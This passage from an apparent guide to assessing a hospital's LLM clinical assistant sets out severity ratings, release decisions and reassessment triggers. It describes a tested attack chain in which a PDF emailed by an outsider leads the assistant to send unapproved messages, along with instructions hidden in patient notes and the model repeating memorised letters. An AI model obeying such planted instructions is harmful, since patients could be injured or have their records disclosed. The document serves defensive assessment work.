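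| Level | Impact on one patient | Reach | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Inconvenience | One patient at a time | Requires an insider, or control of a supplier or clinic |
| Medium | Harm that staff can put right | Up to 100 patients | Requires an account, a password or private facts about a patient |
| High | Injury, or disclosure of medical details | More than 100 patients | Requires only the ability to send the hospital a document or message |

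A finding's severity starts at its impact level. It falls by one level if reach and ease are both low and rises by one if both are high, so a high-impact finding can become critical. The assessors use this rule instead of multiplying the levels, for the reasons Krisper gives. They also record each finding's original numbers, because a high reach could mean 101 patients or 20,000. Two assessors rate each finding separately and then discuss any differences.

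| Finding | Impact | Reach | Ease | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats past letters | High | High | Medium | High |
| The index ignores ward permissions | High | High | Medium | High |
| The index accepts PDFs from unknown senders | High | Low | High | High |
| The messaging tool accepts unapproved messages | High | High | Medium | High |
| The supplier can replace the model unnoticed | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
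| An outsider's PDF leads to unapproved messages | High | High | High | Critical |

The assessors rate the chain in the last row as a separate finding. They take its impact and reach from the final result and its ease from the hardest step. The messaging tool by itself has medium ease because an attacker would need the assistant's credentials to exploit it. The chain requires only an email with a PDF attached, because the assistant already has those credentials. With the three wordings that worked, the assistant sent a message in 47% of runs. If the runs are independent, three requests for a letter give about an 85% chance of at least one message (1 − 0.53³), so the failed runs offer little protection.

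Assessors rate the severity of a chain of flaws only after testing it from beginning to end. Until then, they report it as a suspected route, since an unnoticed control could break it. Each flaw also keeps its own rating, because a fix that breaks the chain can leave the other flaws in place.

### Deciding on release

The assessors recommend a decision but don't make it. The US agencies advise organisations to start or resume a deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. In the example, the hospital's medical director decides, because the worst consequences would be injuries to patients and the disclosure of their records. The project's manager would be a poor choice because they have promised the wards a launch date.

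The medical director considers a limited 12-week release on the orthopaedic ward. The assistant would be read-only, so it could read notes and draft letters but not send messages, book appointments or change records.

| Finding | Decision | Condition | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats past letters | Blocks any release of the fine-tuned model | Use the supplier's original model with fictitious sample letters, after repeating the model tests | Head of clinical informatics |
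| The index ignores ward permissions | Blocks any release | The new permission filter passes its retest | Manager of the software team |
| The index accepts PDFs from unknown senders | Allows the limited release | Keep all outside PDFs out of the index; clinicians read them separately | Manager of the software team |
| The messaging and booking tools accept unapproved actions | Allows the limited release | Withdraw the assistant's credentials for both tools | Managers of the two services |
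| The supplier can replace the model unnoticed | Allows the limited release | The application rejects unapproved versions; the new contract is due within 12 weeks | Chief information officer |
| The model may follow instructions hidden in notes | Accepted for 12 weeks | The assistant has no tools, and clinicians check every draft | Medical director |
| Nobody has verified that the supplier deletes prompts | Accepted for 12 weeks | The supplier provides an auditor's report before any wider release | Medical director |

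The critical chain doesn't block the limited release, because that version has neither outside PDFs nor a messaging tool. The index fault is less severe but does block it. Only one ward would use the assistant, but it could still retrieve notes from other wards, so an orthopaedic clerk could look up a psychiatric patient.

The limited version also needs a short test before anyone uses it. The testers repeat the direct calls to both tools, and this time every call should fail. Hiding the "send message" button would not be enough, since the assistant might still have working credentials. The testers also repeat the hidden-instruction runs, this time using the original model, because the earlier results came from the fine-tuned one. They plant the instructions in fictitious patients' notes.

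Each accepted risk needs a named owner, a reason and an expiry date. Kressel and colleagues list other ways of dealing with residual risk, including insurance and contingency planning. Insurance could pay some of the hospital's costs after a leak, but it couldn't make a patient's diagnosis private again. If the medical director doesn't renew an acceptance within the 12 weeks, the hospital switches the assistant off. Without this rule, a temporary exception could last for years because nobody remembers to review it.

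A limited release exposes real patients to a system with known weaknesses. The hospital can defend it only if other controls prevent the serious harm, as withdrawing the credentials prevents unapproved messages. Protection against the model's accepted weakness still depends on clinicians noticing errors, so the hospital should first run the planted-error test described earlier. If the orthopaedic clinicians miss most of the planted errors, the medical director should not accept this risk.

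Twelve weeks without an incident would be weak evidence that the assistant can resist attacks, because few outsiders would know it existed. The hospital should therefore extend the release only when the relevant repairs have passed their retests. It can restore outside PDFs once the checks on senders work, and each tool once it rejects unapproved actions.

### What reopens the assessment

The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. They list new models, new regulations and security incidents as examples of triggers. Annual assessments alone would be too infrequent for the hospital, which might add a tool two weeks after one. The data-flow diagram shows which tests a change affects.

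| Event | What may no longer hold | Tests to repeat or add |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Results that depend on the model's behaviour | Memorised text, hidden instructions, version checks |
| New tool | Limits on what the assistant can do | Direct calls, approvals, one complete route from an outsider's document to the tool |
| New data source | Assumptions about who can write to the prompt | Sender checks, permissions, deletion |
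| Wider user group | Assumptions about who can ask and what they may see | Queries from each new role, limits on requests |
| Incident | The control that failed, and others like it | The failed control, logs, alarms, shutdown |

Most of these events don't require another 26-day assessment. Assessing a new tool might take three days, including updating the diagram. But if the hospital changed supplier, it should plan a full assessment, because the model, contract and hosting arrangement would all be new.

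People may not recognise a change as significant. For example, a second ward may receive documents from clinics that the first never dealt with, even though adding it looks like an administrative step. An engineer could also make ten small edits to the system prompt, none of which seems to justify a test. The hospital can avoid arguments about what counts as significant by requiring a review of every flow that a change affects, even if the review takes only ten minutes.

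After an incident, staff need to preserve the index, prompts and logs before repairing anything, or investigators may be unable to work out what happened. The US agencies advise checking that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an AI agent. They also encourage organisations to report near misses. At the hospital, a near miss might be an odd sentence that a clinician finds in a draft and deletes. If the clinician reports it, the assessors can trace the sentence to its source and find out whether the same text has reached other letters.
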